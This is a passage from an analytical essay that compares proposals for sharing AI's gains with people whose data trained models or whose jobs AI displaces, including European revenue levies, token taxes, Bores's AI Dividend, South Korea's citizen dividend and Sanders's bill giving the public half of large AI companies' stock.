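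The payment is also small compared with what the whole occupation could lose. If 100 bankers each work 200 hours at $150 an hour, they earn $3 million in total. If the resulting model eliminates 1,000 jobs that pay $100,000 a year, the bankers who held them lose $100 million in the first year, and most of them were paid nothing for training the model.

Defenders of paid data work can reply that AI trained on workers' data may make them more productive without eliminating their jobs, and that some jobs are safe for now. McCullough and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that found robots could replace people at a reasonable cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. A plumber who films repairs today could therefore earn extra money for years before a robot competes with him, if it ever does. This reply is much weaker for translators and programmers, whose work AI can already do well.

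Refusing to take part is therefore unlikely to help, but a union could bargain for more than an hourly rate, such as a share of the model's revenue for a fund that supports everyone in the occupation who later loses work. Like any data union, it would need to bargain before the company has the data. McCullough and colleagues want stronger labor laws and more power for workers over how companies collect their data.

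### A levy on AI revenue in Europe

Licensing deals and data work leave out most of the people whose material trained the models. In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy on AI companies' revenue to support European culture. In November the think tank Open Future published a more detailed plan, which it drew up after consulting Mistral and others. The table compares the two proposals, using ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* and Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026).

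| | Mistral | Open Future |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Commercial providers of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones | Companies that sell access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content, including foreign ones |
| Funding base | Revenue, at a suggested 1 to 1.5 percent | A percentage of EU revenue from selling access to models |
| Who distributes the money | A central European fund | A single EU fund, partly through royalty societies |
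| Who receives it | New content and cultural industries | Creators, copyright owners, libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters |
| What companies get in return | Protection from lawsuits over training on material available online | The right to train on public content even if its owner objects |

EU law now lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has opted out. A photographer can opt out by putting a notice on her website. Under Open Future's plan, the notice would no longer prevent training, but she would have a right to payment. She could still keep her pictures out of training by putting them behind a paywall. Companies would still need whatever permission they need today to have a chatbot look up her material while answering questions.

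Open Future mainly argues that individual licensing mostly happens between the largest AI companies and the largest copyright owners. The deals with public prices support this. Unlike News Corp, an individual poet can't hire lawyers to negotiate with Meta, and small AI developers can't afford to negotiate with thousands of publishers. A levy would let both sides avoid these negotiations.

The proposed European levy would charge companies for sales in Europe rather than for copying training data. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* argues that the value of the copying often becomes clear only once a company sells a product. A company couldn't escape the levy by training its model outside Europe. Research would be exempt, and so would releasing a model under an open-source license, until someone sold access to the model.

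Open Future's plan partly addresses Izyumenko's concern. It reserves a share of the money for authors and performers and bars them from signing away their right to payment. Without this ban, a publisher could take an author's share by adding a line to its standard contract. The size of the reserved share is still undecided.

Royalty societies would have to decide how much each creator gets, and they couldn't measure everyone's effect on the models any better than a dividend agency could. Many European countries add a small charge to the price of phones and blank discs to compensate artists for private copying, and the societies already divide that money roughly, using sales figures and surveys. If they divided the proposed levy the same way, a popular novelist would get a noticeable payment and an unknown blogger might get none.

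Many copyright owners oppose the idea. European Business Magazine compares Mistral's proposal to a "compulsory purchase order," because a creator would get a fixed payment and lose the power to refuse. The AI Dividend's compulsory license has the same drawback. Open Future's paywall exception may not help an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to attract clients, because a paywall would hide her drawings from them as well as from AI companies.

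A compulsory scheme could also conflict with the Berne Convention, an international treaty that allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't unreasonably harm authors. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that a license covering nearly every work might be too broad to count as a special case. Supporters can answer that the right to refuse is worth little to someone who can't tell whether a company has ignored her refusal. This is a good argument for small creators, but not for News Corp, which would rather keep negotiating.

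The developers of the Dutch language model GPT-NL promised copyright owners half of its license revenue, a far larger share than Mistral suggests. But Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* points out that half will amount to very little if the model can't compete with the leading ones. A 1 percent levy on every successful model could easily bring in more, so the choice of funding base matters as well as the percentage.

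Still, the levy would not raise much per person. For every €10 billion that AI companies earn from selling access to models in the EU, a 1.5 percent levy would raise €150 million. Divided among the EU's 450 million residents, that is 33 cents each. If the fund instead paid only the nearly 8 million people who work in cultural jobs, each would get about €19 a year. They would get less under Open Future's plan, which would give part of the money to libraries and museums.

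Small payments for old work may also do little to encourage new work. A study for the European Parliament (2025) reports that creators produce less after they learn that their work trains AI, and argues that policy should focus on sustaining the supply of new, high-quality data. This supports Mistral's preference for spending on new content. But a grant for a new film would not compensate a retired translator whose published translations helped to train the models.

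In India, a government working paper from December 2025 similarly proposes that AI companies pay a share of their revenue to registered copyright owners. Bot Populi criticizes the proposal for leaving out the wider commons. Open Future's proposal would give a fixed share to the institutions that maintain the commons, but not to the volunteers who wrote the material.

### Paying only creators who have lost money

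Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes paying people for the harm that AI does to their income, regardless of how much their data contributed. He set out the plan in an October 2026 essay, *Permission to Learn*, which Brinsa (2026) discusses in *Involuntary Credit*. Under it, AI companies could train on anything without asking. A creator could later claim the difference between what she would have earned if the AI had never existed and what she actually earns, as long as the loss exceeded a threshold.

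Suppose the threshold is $5,000. An illustrator who would have earned $50,000 but now earns $30,000 could claim $20,000 from the AI company. An illustrator who lost $4,000 would get nothing. A novelist whose books were used to train the model would also get nothing if they still sold as well as before.

The economic reasoning comes from Gans (2024), *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which assumes that a developer who needs millions of works can't negotiate with all of their owners. Requiring permission anyway might prevent useful models from being built, while requiring no payment might lead some creators to stop working. In Gans's model, having developers pay for serious losses afterwards can be better for society than either rule, because developers can train their models and creators still have a reason to produce new work.

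Brinsa's main objection is that somebody has to prove the loss. The illustrator's income might have fallen because of AI, a recession or a change in taste, and she would need an expert to separate their effects. If the expert charges $25,000, a claim for $20,000 isn't worth making. Gans's model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can see each creator's loss after the AI appears. In his essay, he concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed."

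The illustrator would also have to decide whom to charge. If her former clients now use five image generators, each company could blame the other four. A joint fund could collect from all five, and an official formula based on the average fall in illustrators' incomes could replace individual proof. That would be cheaper but would overpay some illustrators and underpay others.

Gans's plan also carries a political risk. It needs a new law, while a court can decide that training is fair use without one. Gans has supported the fair use argument in the case against OpenAI. If OpenAI wins and Congress never passes the compensation plan, creators will have lost their strongest claim and gained nothing in return. Brinsa doesn't think Gans wants this, but rightly argues that people should judge the proposal by what happens if only half of it is adopted.

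Of the payments in use or under discussion here, Gans's comes closest to income support, because it depends on what a person has lost. But it covers only creators. A freelance translator might qualify if she still owns the rights to the work that trained the model, but a call-center worker would not, even if she had lost her whole salary to the same technology.

### How many people the payments reach

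The Anthropic settlement probably covers more recipients than any other payment AI companies have made. Its administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants, including publishers. Mercor has 30,000 contractors. Licensing deals mostly pay companies, and how many writers benefit depends on their contracts. By comparison, US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, for all kinds of reasons.

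The payments can help the people they reach. An author with three books in the settlement, each with a publisher, will get about $4,700, which might cover two or three months' rent. But she gets it only once, and she gets it because Anthropic pirated her books, whether or not she needs the money. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, starts when someone loses a job and pays them every week while they look for another.

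Data work provides regular pay while it lasts. But developers pay lawyers to teach a model legal research only while the model is still poor at it, so the data work and the ordinary jobs could disappear together. A levy on AI companies' revenue would avoid that problem, because their revenue should grow as their products replace more workers. But the European plans would spend the money on creators and cultural institutions, so a laid-off warehouse worker would still receive nothing.

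## Dividends paid from taxes on AI: Alex Bores, token taxes and South Korea

Several proposals would tax AI or share its profits without tracing anyone's data. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, published a plan called the AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. It would tax AI and send money directly to Americans, whether or not they had ever written or recorded anything, so a laid-off warehouse worker might get something from it. Other politicians and executives have proposed similar taxes, and a senior South Korean official suggested paying citizens a dividend from the profits of the AI boom.

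### Bores's AI Dividend

In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares his plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. AI executives say they want to replace human labor entirely, and he thinks the government should prepare in case they succeed.

Payments would start only after signs of serious damage to the job market. Bores lists three possible triggers:

- A lasting fall in the share of people who are working or looking for work.
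- Falling or squeezed wages in the industries AI affects.
- A rapid rise in productivity due to AI, without matching growth in jobs.

He wants these conditions to start the payments automatically, so that politicians don't have to decide. But his list contains no numbers, so politicians would have to write them into the law.

Some of these signs can appear without AI. The share of Americans working or looking for work has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, largely because the population has aged. After the 2001 recession, productivity grew quickly while employment kept falling for nearly two years. Officials would have to work out how much of any change came from AI, which economists already struggle to do. National figures could also stay normal while one occupation collapsed, though the wage trigger might catch that.

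Once the payments began, the money would fund direct payments, training and education, and public oversight of AI. Bores doesn't say in his article how large the payments would be or how to divide the money. It's also unclear who would qualify. Bores and Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* both refer to direct payments to "Americans," but *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* describes payments to people whose jobs AI has replaced.

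Bores would raise the money in three ways, starting with a modest tax on commercial AI use, measured in tokens.

He would also have the government take warrants in leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the government's warrants let it buy them at $500. The warrants would be worthless if the price never passed $500, but at $1,500 the government could make $1,000 per share. Bores likes warrants because they would pay off only if AI companies were wildly successful at replacing workers, which is when people would most need the money. But if competition kept AI cheap, it could replace millions of workers without making any developer's shares rise fivefold.

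Bores's third change would reduce the write-off for AI investment that "leads to less work" and make hiring cheaper. Like Yang, he thinks the tax system favors machines, because companies can write off AI investments but pay extra tax when they hire.

Federal law currently lets companies deduct the whole cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. This write-off gives equipment only a small advantage over workers, because employers can deduct wages in full too. The extra tax on hiring is mainly payroll tax, which adds 7.65 percent to most wages. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 million of servers saves $210,000 immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total but wait for most of it. At 8 percent interest, that delay would cost about $29,000, or 3 percent of the price of the servers, which would rarely change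 a decision to automate.

The rule would also miss many employers that replace people. A bank that replaces its call center with AI usually subscribes to a service, so it has no equipment to write off.

Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) report that Bores lost the eight-way Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, after AI industry giants spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposed Bores. Bores had also co-written New York's AI safety law, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the dividend.

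### A charge per token or a share of the price

The best-known token tax is Dario Amodei's, which Yang adopted. In 2025 Amodei suggested that 3 percent of any money made from a language model should go to the government to redistribute. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said, as quoted by The Decoder, but he thought it a reasonable solution. By June 2026 he was considering a broader tax. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports his view that lasting job losses could make a basic income necessary, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains.

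Amodei's token tax is a percentage of revenue rather than a charge per token. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Raghavan and Schneier's fee on generated words is about 1,500 times as high.

Like that fee, Cuban's charge would raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. At 50 cents per million output tokens, it would double the price of GPT-6 Luna's output, whereas Amodei's tax would add 3 percent to the price of any model. Cuban hopes to make the operators of large models more efficient, but his charge would give customers less reason to switch to a smaller model, which is often the easiest way to save computing power.

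Companies could also reduce a per-token charge by making their tokens longer, because developers decide how to divide text into tokens. A developer that doubled the length of its tokens would need half as many for the same answer and owe half as much tax. Doing this would not reduce a percentage tax.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to prevent such tricks in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which he introduced with two colleagues in August 2026. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount:

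- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process.
- 3 percent of what it earns from AI services, including some deals with related companies.

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services a year, but gives away so many answers that all its tokens would be worth $2 billion. It would owe the larger of $30 million on its revenue and $40 million on its tokens, so it would pay $40 million.

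Both rates would rise if unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, passed 5 percent. This trigger is easier to apply than Bores's because the government already publishes the figure every month. But an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, when companies could least afford it.

Casar would use the money to create jobs instead of paying a dividend. The jobs would be in fields such as home building, child care and elder care, with at least 30 hours of work a week and health insurance. In a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" because Americans want to work. He also criticizes relying on job training alone to respond to mass unemployment, which he compares to swimming lessons on the Titanic.

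### What a 3 percent tax would raise

Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of that month (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). The table applies several taxes to the two companies' combined $131 billion. It applies Cuban's charge to all the text that Google's models process for other companies' software.

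| Tax | Raised per year | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $3.9 billion | $12 |
| 10 percent of their revenue | $13.1 billion | $39 |
| 50 cents per million tokens through Google's API | $8.4 billion | $25 |
| All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $131 billion | $385 |

These amounts are rough because they include sales and use outside the United States, which an American tax probably wouldn't cover, and leave out other developers. Still, a 3 percent tax would pay each resident about a dollar a month, and even taking every dollar the two companies earn would pay only $32.

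Bores's payments would begin only after AI had grown much larger, but even if the two companies earned ten times as much, 3 percent would be only $116 per resident a year.

If only displaced workers received the same $3.9 billion, payments would be much larger, at about $27,600 for each job cut that employers blamed on AI from January to November 2026. Under Casar's plan, the money would pay for about 52,000 new jobs if each cost $75,000 a year including benefits.

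A government would also struggle to predict how much the tax would raise. Mills (2026) corrected earlier estimates of OpenAI's revenue in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. A government that budgeted using those earlier estimates would have overestimated its tax receipts from OpenAI alone by $600 million.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to save the money first and decide later how to spend it, as Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He has said DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its own AI use, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. At that rate, taxing OpenAI's and Anthropic's present revenue for five years would raise about $65 billion, which could pay for longer unemployment benefits. If Bores's tax began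 only when his triggers were met, its fund would be empty when people first needed it. But legislators would be tempted to spend a large fund with no fixed purpose on something else, as Alaska's legislators have been with the state's oil fund.

### Free answers, private machines and falling prices

A tax on revenue collects nothing from AI that nobody pays for. If Google replaced its support staff with its own model, it would save their wages without selling anything. Free chatbot answers also escape the tax unless it covers advertising revenue. Casar's token calculation could reach both uses, depending on the wording. PRIA describes a tax on tokens that companies process, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on tokens they sell.

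Companies could also hide AI revenue by bundling AI with other products. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller could argue that the assistant accounts for only $2 of the price. Tax officials would need a rule for dividing the price, such as valuing the assistant at what it costs when sold separately.

A model that runs on a customer's own computers is harder to tax. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it without buying tokens. Casar would tax a company that uses such a model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs. A law firm that stopped hiring paralegals could say its model just helped existing staff work faster, and an auditor would find that hard to disprove.

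At 3 percent, few companies would change models just to avoid the tax. A firm that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $30,000 by switching to a private model, which might not cover the salary of the technician who maintains it. At 30 percent it would save $300,000, and many more firms would switch. The low rates that are easiest to collect would therefore pay people almost nothing.

Moving computers abroad shouldn't help a company much if the tax applies to sales to American customers. Such a tax can be charged based on where the customer is, as European value-added taxes already are. Critics worry that taxes will drive data centers overseas, but the warnings collected in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* are about tax breaks and rules for the data centers themselves. A sales tax would work less well when the customer is a multinational company, which could have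 a foreign subsidiary buy the AI, do the work abroad and send the results to its American office.

A percentage tax raises less money when AI prices fall, even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose an insurer replaces 100 clerks with AI that costs $1 million a year. At 3 percent, the government collects $30,000. If the price of AI then falls by 90 percent, the government collects $3,000, though the clerks still have no jobs. A per-token charge would avoid this, because the insurer would use as many tokens as before.

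So far, falling token prices haven't reduced total spending on AI. In June 2026, Fortune reported an economist's warning that companies were spending more on AI as tokens got cheaper. As long as that continues, a percentage tax can raise more money each year. But revenue would depend on how much companies spend on AI, and there is no reason to expect that to match the number of people who have lost work.

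### South Korea's citizen dividend

The AI boom had greatly increased the profits of South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which sell memory chips for the world's data centers. In a Facebook post, Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed returning some of the gains to all citizens. Stock traders in Seoul were trying to interpret the post on May 12, 2026.

The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1 percent that day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). Many investors thought Kim wanted a new tax on company profits. He then explained that he meant "excess tax revenue," the extra money existing taxes bring in during the boom. The index then recovered part of its loss and closed 2.29 percent down, with Samsung and SK Hynix down by similar amounts, according to Kaohoon International's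 *South Korean Stocks Drop Sharply*.

The post may not have caused the fall. The Kospi had risen nearly 80 percent since the start of the year, so many investors had large profits to protect, and Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* found it difficult to draw a direct link. But the partial recovery after Kim's clarification suggests that fear of a new tax contributed.

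The presidential office quickly said that Kim had expressed a personal view. President Lee Jae-myung, who had paid Gyeonggi's data dividend as governor, did not disown the idea. He accused some news outlets of spreading false reports and repeated that Kim was talking about excess tax revenue, according to Particle.news' *AI Windfall ‘Public Dividend’ Idea Jolts South Korea Stocks*. The opposition accused the government of trying to take companies' profits. Financial News (2026) reported that the ruling party's chief spokesperson rejected that charge on May 14 and denied that Kim had caused the market's fall.

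Kim based his argument on decades of public investment, not on data. He said the gains were "not the result of any single company" and rested on a foundation all citizens had built over half a century, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). This argument suits chip makers better than a data claim would. Memory chips aren't trained on anyone's writing, but Samsung does depend on engineers from Korean schools and on the country's roads and power grid.

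The dividend could be far larger than anything South Korea could raise by selling data. Every 10 trillion won of excess revenue would pay each of the country's nearly 52 million people about 193,000 won, roughly 1,600 times Gyeonggi's 120 won. But it would be an unreliable income, because chip profits rise and fall sharply. In 2023, when sales slumped, the government collected about 56 trillion won less tax than forecast, so a dividend from excess revenue would have paid nothing. Paying everyone 100,000 won a month, the bottom of the most popular range in Gyeonggi's survey, would cost about 62 trillion won every year.

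### Taxing AI without the data claim

A tax on AI is much easier to collect if it isn't tied to data. Tax officials can work from sales records without finding out what a model learned from or whose writing mattered most. They can also tax companies that never trained a model, such as chip makers, and a developer can't reduce its bill by switching to synthetic data.

However, the government then needs another reason to single out AI. Writers from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simple taxes with low rates, argue in Fortune (2026) that the personal computer did not change the principles of good taxation and that AI does not either. Supporters can use the data claim to answer this directly, because AI companies, unlike tractor makers, used other people's work without paying for it.

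Bores and Casar answer mainly that AI could harm workers. Bores argues that no earlier technology had makers who openly aimed to replace all human labor. That is a good reason to prepare for mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to tax every use of AI. A hospital that uses AI to find tumors its doctors would have missed may not replace anyone, yet it would pay the same percentage as a bank that uses AI to close its call center. Kim's argument, by contrast, is too broad, because South Korea's citizens also built the foundation for its shipyards and car factories.

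Bores still invokes the data claim when he writes that AI companies' wealth is "built off our data, our ideas, our work." This may help to persuade voters, but the taxes and payments he proposes don't depend on it.

The insurance argument also changes when people get paid. If AI companies owe people for their data, they owe them now, even if nobody ever loses a job, whereas insurance pays only after jobs are lost. With unemployment at 4 percent in November 2026, Bores's plan would probably not have started paying yet, so a worker who had already lost her job to AI would have to wait until enough other people lost theirs.

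## Public shares in AI companies: the Sanders bill and the companies' offers

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would take effect 90 days after becoming law, whether or not unemployment had risen. The largest AI companies would then have to give the public half of their stock, and Congress could pay everyone in the country an equal share of what the stock earned.

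Stock has an advantage over profit as a funding base, because investors who expect later profits may value a developer at hundreds of billions of dollars even while it reports losses. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) says the bill builds on a proposal by two professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They argue that companies that pay in stock can no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax office.

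### Which companies would pay, and how

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes revenue from running AI data centers, making chips and other equipment for them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many.

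Companies would pay the tax in new shares rather than cash. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them all to the Treasury, because it couldn't hand over 50 of the existing shares. Someone who owned 10 of the original shares would then own 10 of 200, so her stake would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

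The government would get half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes. Anthropic's founders, for example, kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tax would cut their share to about 25 percent.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe more each time it issued new shares. If OpenAI paid an engineer partly with 1,000 new shares, it would have to issue another 1,000 to the public fund. This would keep the public's stake at 50 percent, and the private owners would bear all the dilution whenever the company raised money.

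A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 percent. Businesses that bought more than about $25 million of AI equipment or services in a year would have to report the seller to the tax office, which would make it hard for a large AI company to hide. A company usually couldn't avoid paying by moving its headquarters abroad if the same people still owned or ran it.

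Companies that also have non-AI businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business. The separated business couldn't lend to, share directors with or enter a joint venture with a non-AI company. Sanders announced the plan in a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, in which he admits that owning part of such a company "is complicated."

Separating Google's AI business from its other businesses would be complicated. Its models answer questions in its search engine and draft messages in its email service, so officials would have to decide which of these products belonged to the AI business. Google also bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the time of the public offering, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The bill prohibits a company with any non-AI business from holding an AI company, so Google might have to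 sell those shares too. The American government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s took two years.

### The claim about data and the equal payment

Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity." Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that Sanders told reporters every tweet, email and article people write is part of AI. The claim is better supported for tweets and articles than for emails, because developers have relied mainly on text that people made public.

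Under the Sanders bill, what a company owes doesn't depend on its use of data. A chip maker would owe half of its stock even if it had never trained a model. A developer that had licensed all its training data would owe the same share as one that had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Vincent's tax on commons rent, by contrast, would reward the developer with the licenses.

The data argument also doesn't clearly support paying everyone the same amount, because two claims in the bill's findings are hard to reconcile. One is that AI is "a public resource," which would give everyone an equal claim, as Alaskans have to their oil. The other is that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and other people. If the companies stole a novelist's work, she could reasonably object to the government dividing the compensation among 340 million people.

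She would at least keep her right to sue, because the Sanders bill, unlike Raghavan and Schneier's AI Dividend, doesn't give companies a license to train on public data. But the public would own half of any company she sued. If the fund had owned half of Anthropic when the company paid authors $1.5 billion, the settlement would have cost the public about $750 million.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

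Bernie Sanders's arithmetic is correct. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his Senate office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, which is $1,029 for each of 340 million residents, or about $86 a month.

The fund would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion by October, judging by Axios's estimate that 5 percent of the company could be worth $100 billion or more. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth nearly $2 trillion, but much of that value came from rockets and satellites. Together the three make up about a third of the $14 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chip makers and the AI businesses of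 companies such as Google and Microsoft. A fund holding half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, and nothing else, could pay each resident about $210 a year.

The payment is also less certain than the press release suggests. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to do so. It could spend the money on health care, education, housing or the environment instead of checks. Alaska's legislature faces a similar choice every year and has often reduced the dividend.

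A more basic problem is that shares don't produce cash unless the company pays dividends or the owner sells some. Munis reported that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. When a reporter asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens."

If all the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends as the fund. That is more than five times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Large American companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1 percent of their market value. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per resident.

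The alternative is to sell shares. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, warns that this would steadily reduce the government's stake and might eventually leave no revenue. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 24 percent in 14 years. But if the share price rose by 5 percent a year, the remaining shares would be worth about as much as the original ones, and the payments could continue, although the government would have less control over the companies.

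Selling on this scale would also be difficult. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale. The fund would have to sell three times that much stock every year, which would probably push prices down.

Under the bill, no payment from the fund "shall require" the sale of its shares. This could mean that the fund may never sell shares to pay people, or only that nobody can force it to. Under the stricter reading, the public would keep its votes, but laid-off workers who need rent money now might have to wait years for the companies to pay dividends.

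### How the tax could lower the companies' value

The $7 trillion estimate uses the companies' value before the tax, but the tax could change that value. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose people for the companies' boards. The bill tells the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, which means being able to pay debts. It doesn't list earning a good return as a goal.

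The fund's directors could pursue these goals even when doing so hurt the company financially, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Private investors would presumably pay less for shares in such a company. If the companies lost 30 percent of their value, the payment would fall from $1,029 to $720.

The fund might also have to choose between protecting jobs and paying dividends. Suppose a company plans to sell a model that could replace half of the country's call-center workers. The fund's directors could oppose the sale to protect those jobs, but the public would then lose its share of the profits, which might also have helped workers.

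Sanders replies that the public can't lose money, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." This is true of the Treasury, which would pay nothing for the shares. But many Americans own shares in AI companies through their retirement accounts. If a worker has $30,000 in an index fund, and a third of the fund is in AI companies covered by the bill, the tax would cost her about $5,000. She would need nearly five years of $1,029 annual payments to make that up. Someone with no savings would gain the most, because they would lose nothing to the tax.

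### Objections to public ownership

The Washington Post's editorial board argues in *Government ownership is a path to poverty* (2026) that the tax would scare off investors. It says America produces so much new wealth partly because investors trust the government not to seize what they build. In theory, taking half of an existing company doesn't discourage investment if investors believe the government will never do it again, because they have already made the investment that built the company. But the bill would also apply to every new company that grew large enough.

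Suppose a robotics company has annual sales of $190 million and is worth $3 billion. If its sales rose above $200 million, its owners would lose stock worth $1.5 billion. They would have a very strong reason to keep sales below that level, and potential investors would expect this. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid the sudden jump.

The companies would still pay ordinary corporate tax. Of every $100 in profit taxed at the 21 percent federal rate, the government would collect $21 and the fund would own half of the remaining $79, bringing the public's total share to $60.50. Supporters can answer that AI investors hope to multiply their money many times over and would still do well with half. That may be true of the most successful companies, but investors count on those successes to make up for the companies that fail.

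The Post's editorial also points out that ordinary people can already buy shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and other AI companies. This is a weak reply to Sanders, because buying shares takes money. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, and a worker living on unemployment benefits is unlikely to have much left to invest. The editorial makes a better point when it warns that today's leading AI companies may fade, as the computer makers Wang and Commodore did. Sanders's fund would partly protect against that by owning half of every large AI company, including new ones.

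Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that governments have misused such funds, as when Vladimir Putin drained Russia's to pay for the war in Ukraine, but concedes that anything so bad is unlikely in the United States. It also warns that requiring government approval for every advance would delay useful products, such as software that detects breast cancer earlier. That overstates the fund's power under the bill. The fund would get votes and board seats, and boards don't normally approve each product. But a board split equally between two camps could easily deadlock on large decisions.

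### A government that owns the companies it regulates

In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. The government already regulates AI companies, buys from them and can prosecute them, and he worries that it couldn't do these things neutrally if it also owned half of them. For example, if a safety agency wanted to delay a new model, the delay might reduce everyone's dividend just before an election.

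Avi-Yonah raises the opposite concern. If AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government, as an owner, for failing to stop it. He still thinks the case for public control is strong, and he would go further than Bearer-Friend and Polcz by giving the government a "golden share," a single share that lets it veto major decisions. This would give the government control without half of the profits, so it would not add to displaced workers' incomes.

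David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warns that giving a government that control risks "corporate-government fusion". He predicts that officials could use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and reserve benefits for people who behave as the government wants (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He also blames AI executives for frightening the public with talk of mass job losses, and says he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on them.

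Sanders openly wants the government to have this power. He argues that fewer than a dozen oligarchs now make the decisions, and that the public should be able to block the harmful ones. His bill tries to keep the commission independent in several ways:

- The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them.
- At most four of the seven could belong to the same party.
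- The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.
- They couldn't own AI stock, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving.
- They would have to publish their votes at least every three months.

These rules would help, but they have gaps. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three, so one party could control every list. The Supreme Court has also been weakening limits on the president's power to remove officials. If the limit in this bill were struck down, a president could replace the commissioners and gain half of the votes in every large AI company. Sacks's predictions are extreme, but the bill's supporters have reason to consider how it would work under a president they distrust.

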